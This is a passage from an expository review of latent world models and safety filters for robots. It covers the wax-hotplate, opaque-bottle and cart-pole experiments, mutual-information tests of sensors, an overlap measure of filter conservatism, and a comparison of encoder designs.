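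Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, separately require that a faithful model predict its own next latent state correctly and that it never give two different situations the same latent state. They tested three kinds of world model on three simple simulated tasks, and none met both. Some still earned high rewards, so success at a task doesn't show that a model's latent state is complete.

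### Wax on a hotplate

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, ran the hotplate experiment mentioned earlier. A robot arm held a pan of wax over the plate, and a latent safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. They recorded 180 runs in which a person moved the arm up and down, and used an infrared camera to label the moments when the wax was too hot. They trained one filter on ordinary camera images and another on both ordinary and infrared images.

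The camera-only filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while the filter with infrared lifted it every time. The camera-only filter intervened earlier on average, but its backup policy then usually left the pan on the plate.

A simulation by the same researchers suggests why. A small vehicle drives over a hot area, and the camera shows that it has burned only after it leaves. With infrared, the backup policy drove the vehicle off the hot area in time to avoid a burn. Without infrared, the policy stopped the vehicle on the hot area, where it burned without the camera showing it.

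The safety value explains this choice. Suppose the classifier gives a score of −1 to a visibly burned vehicle and 1 to everything else, and half of the recorded exits reveal a burn. The camera can't show how hot the vehicle is now, so the expected value of leaving is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

The value of staying is 1 because no vehicle looks burned in any image of it on the hot area. The backup policy picks the action with the higher value, so it stays.

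Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the latent state can't determine whether the present situation is safe.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In a prediction gap, the latent state can show that a failure has happened but not that one is coming. To study this, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera can capture rice spilled on the table but not rice inside the bottle. A second model also received images from a touch sensor, which can help distinguish a full bottle from an empty one.

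The researchers tilted a full bottle until it spilled 50 times, and checked what probability of failure each model had given the action chunk that caused each spill. The camera-only model could represent a spill, but it gave many of these chunks a lower probability of failure than the model with touch did.

The problem barely showed up in overall accuracy. On held-out 16-step sequences, the camera-only model judged safety correctly 98.2% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the model with touch. Presumably many of the unsafe sequences already had rice on the table, which made them easy to judge. When the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about three-quarters of the time.

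### Measuring what a sensor reveals

Engineers would like to know about an estimation gap before they build a filter. Kim and colleagues propose measuring the mutual information between an image and its safety label, which is how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the label. They freeze the image encoder, train a simple linear classifier on its output, and calculate

share of uncertainty removed = (H − C) / H

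H is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and C is the average penalty for the classifier's predictions, with larger penalties for confident mistakes. A score of 0 means the image didn't help the classifier, and 1 means it removed all uncertainty about the label.

For the wax, the score was 0.221 with the ordinary camera and 0.801 with the infrared camera. If safe and unsafe images were equally common and the classifier were equally sure of every answer, these scores would mean it was right 77% and 97% of the time. Accuracy can look better than this score when one label is much more common than the other. In the vehicle simulation, the classifier was right for 86% of ordinary images, but the score was only 0.182.

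The wax scores are rough because the researchers had only 40 held-out runs and used four of them for the final measurement. The test can also miss information that a linear classifier can't extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) distinguishes all the information in a signal from the part that a method with limited computing power can use.

In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a simulation where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, stiffness and drag. A linear readout recovered drag only weakly from the latent state, but the model's forecasts of how far an object would glide depended on drag almost exactly as they should, so the state held information that the readout missed. In another model, the readout recovered drag almost perfectly, but the model wrongly predicted that objects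 with more drag would glide further. A filter therefore needs both a latent state that contains the hazard and predictions that use it correctly.

### Two remedies and their cost

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model to reconstruct both ordinary and infrared images from ordinary images alone, so the robot needed the infrared camera only while they collected training data. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

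This model scored 0.15 on the mutual-information test, no better than the original camera-only model. Its camera still couldn't show how hot the wax was, but the model seems to have learned that lifting a pan is safer than leaving it on the plate. A low score therefore suggests that a filter may not act at the right time, but it doesn't show that the filter's backup policy will choose the wrong action.

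The filter that used infrared only during training was unnecessarily cautious. The researchers counted the wax as overheated when its average brightness in the infrared image passed 0.75. This filter intervened at an average of 0.522, compared with 0.695 for the filter with an infrared camera, and its timing varied much more.

Experiments by Tan and colleagues support training a model to predict the missing quantity. A linear readout recovered nothing about stiffness when their simulated model received touch readings but wasn't trained to predict them. When the model was trained to predict touch from images alone, the readout scored 0.43, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

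On recordings from a real robot, however, training the model to predict force from images alone didn't make force readable from its internal state. The model had to both receive and predict force readings, which gave a score of 0.88. When it received them but predicted only visual features, the score fell below zero, while an untrained network with the same inputs scored 0.91. Training on visual features alone had made the force information harder to recover. Adding a sensor may therefore achieve little unless training requires the model to retain the sensor's information.

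For the rice, Kim and colleagues kept the same world models but changed the threshold for refusing an action. They used conformal calibration on the 50 spills, aiming to let through at most 12% of the chunks that would cause a spill. This set the threshold at the sixth-lowest failure probability among the 50, which was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model. With the camera-only model, the filter therefore had to refuse any chunk with a predicted spill chance of 2% or more.

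| | Full bottle poured | Empty bottle poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

In 50 trials per condition, both filters came close to the 12% target. But the camera-only filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike, and prevented spills mainly by blocking pours. Calibration limited the harm from the missing information but did not supply that information.

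### Perfect predictions of the wrong things

A latent state can omit a hazard even if the model predicts every later latent state perfectly. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart that balances a pole and must stay on a track. The encoder records the pole's angle and how fast it is turning, but not where the cart is. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart and not on the cart's position, so a model can predict the pole exactly without representing how close the cart is to the end of the track.

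Two simulated runs had identical latent states throughout. One cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, while the other stayed on it until 9 seconds. Between those times, only one cart was safe, but a latent safety filter would have received the same numbers for both.

A monitor that compares predicted and observed latent states also fails here, because the two match. Smaller steps and more frequent checks would not help. The comparison has to include a measurement that depends on the cart's position.

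A missing variable does less harm if its effect is limited. Suppose D is the largest amount by which true safety can fall below a reference value among situations that share a latent state, and the filter doesn't overstate safety at that reference. Then

true safety ≥ reported safety − D

In one of the researchers' examples, a filter always reports a safety of 0.5. When the hidden variable settles quickly, true safety never falls below 0.1, so D is 0.4 and the filter can allow for it. When the variable settles more slowly, true safety can drop below zero. If the variable can grow without limit and safety keeps falling as it grows, no finite margin is enough.

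Mootz and colleagues also trained 60 small encoders for the cart, and required half of them to keep the cart's position readable. This requirement cut the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the centre of the track and 0 is its edge. It did not lower the average error in predicting the latent state, and may have raised it slightly. Engineers who chose an encoder by its prediction error could easily have picked one that did not keep the cart's position readable.

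### Why training can discard a hazard

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that a common training method can reach its lowest possible error while discarding everything a controller needs to keep a system stable. For example, a system may have one part that settles by itself and another whose deviations keep growing unless the controller corrects them. If the first part doesn't depend on the second, an encoder can keep only the first and predict it perfectly. The training also includes a rule against giving every scene the same latent state, but variation in the first part is enough to satisfy it.

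Their remedy is to train the model to infer the robot's actions from the latent states before and after them. In the linear systems they analyse, recovering the actions exactly requires the encoder to keep everything the actions can change within that time. But the robot can't change some hazards, such as a fixed obstacle.

### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

A filter must treat two situations alike if they share a latent state. If an action is dangerous in one and safe in the other, the filter can avoid the danger only by refusing the action in both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, published by Johannes Mootz, Mani Amani and Reza Akhavian in November 2026, gives engineers a way to measure this effect.

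Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so the researchers group similar latent states and actions into cells. A transition is an action taken from a particular state, together with its outcome. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

Suppose engineers have recorded 100 safe transitions and 20 unsafe ones, which fall into four cells.

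| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 |
| C | 25 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 12 |

Cells C and D contain 30 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 30%. Any filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse both C and D to accept none of the 20 unsafe transitions, so it refuses at least 30 safe ones. A filter that refuses only those two cells refuses exactly 30, so 30% is the minimum. The same argument works for any number of cells.

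Refusing only D would cost just 5 safe transitions, but the filter would then accept 8 unsafe ones.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero, no matter what information the encoder had discarded. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders on the same data with similar cells, but it isn't a fixed property of an encoder. The minimum also doesn't apply to a trained classifier that can make different decisions within a cell.

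### Three places to use safety labels

The researchers used the overlap to compare three existing designs. Engineers can train a classifier on the latent state of a finished world model, add the safety labels to the world model's training, or train a separate encoder on the labels and leave the world model unchanged. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) is an example of the third design.

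In each run of the simulated test, a planner pushed a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block somewhere in it. All the encoders received the ball's position and velocity, along with camera images that showed the block. The filter checked five pushes at a time and braked if it refused them. The researchers calibrated every filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| | Classifier on the world model | Labels in the world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
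|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The separate encoder cut the share of runs that ended in a collision from 48% to 7%, and the planner still reached 72% of its goals, the same as without a filter. The other two filters had collisions in only 4% and 1% of runs, but they stopped the planner short of the goal in more than 60% of the runs where it could have reached it.

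To check whether each latent state contained the block, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was. The same pushes were safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The classifier on the world model gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair: it rejected the pushes in 484 pairs and accepted them in 116. When labels were added to the world model's training, the filter decided correctly in both scenes for 10% of pairs, compared with 86% for the separate encoder.

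The world model came from Toso and colleagues and included their remedy. It probably lost track of the block's position because the ball's pushes can't move the block, so that position rarely helps the model work out which pushes the robot made.

The results also show a weakness in calibrating a filter to an overall error rate. All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, but two of them accepted a much larger share when the block was the hazard. Most unsafe actions involved the walls, which never move, so a filter could meet its target while barely accounting for the block.

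The comparison doesn't prove that separating the encoder made the difference. The separate encoder also used a different type of network and learned to predict braking time, and the researchers tried only one weight for the labels when training the world model. A larger weight might have kept the block in its latent state. The refusal rate also depends on more than what the latent state contains. When the researchers gave the same kind of classifier the true positions of the ball and block, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. They have not yet repeated the test with other world models or a real robot.

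### What a second encoder cannot recover

A separate encoder works from the original sensor readings, so it can recover information that the world model's encoder discarded, but not information that the sensors never recorded. If two situations produce identical readings, an encoder will give both the same latent state, however it is trained. A second encoder could find the block in the maze because the camera had recorded it. Given only ordinary images of the wax, it would have as much trouble inferring temperature as the first encoder did.

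Separation can therefore remove blind spots that come from shared training, but those that come from shared sensors remain, and the most direct remedy for them is another sensor. In *Visuo-Tactile World Models*, Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues (2026) point out that a hand around a cup can look the same whether or not it is touching the cup, although only a hand in contact will lift it. Adding touch sensors to their world model reduced the error in its predicted object movements by about a third, and plans made with the model succeeded up to 35% more often on a real robot. *Safe-Night VLA* (2026), which adds a thermal camera to a robot policy, reports that large robot models have largely overlooked thermal data.

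A robot can also act to find out what it doesn't know. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) studies filters that account for what a robot could learn about other agents by interacting with them, which lets the robot be less cautious. The same idea might help with the opaque bottle. Before pouring, a robot with torque sensors in its joints could lift the bottle without tipping it and estimate from its weight whether it holds anything that could spill.
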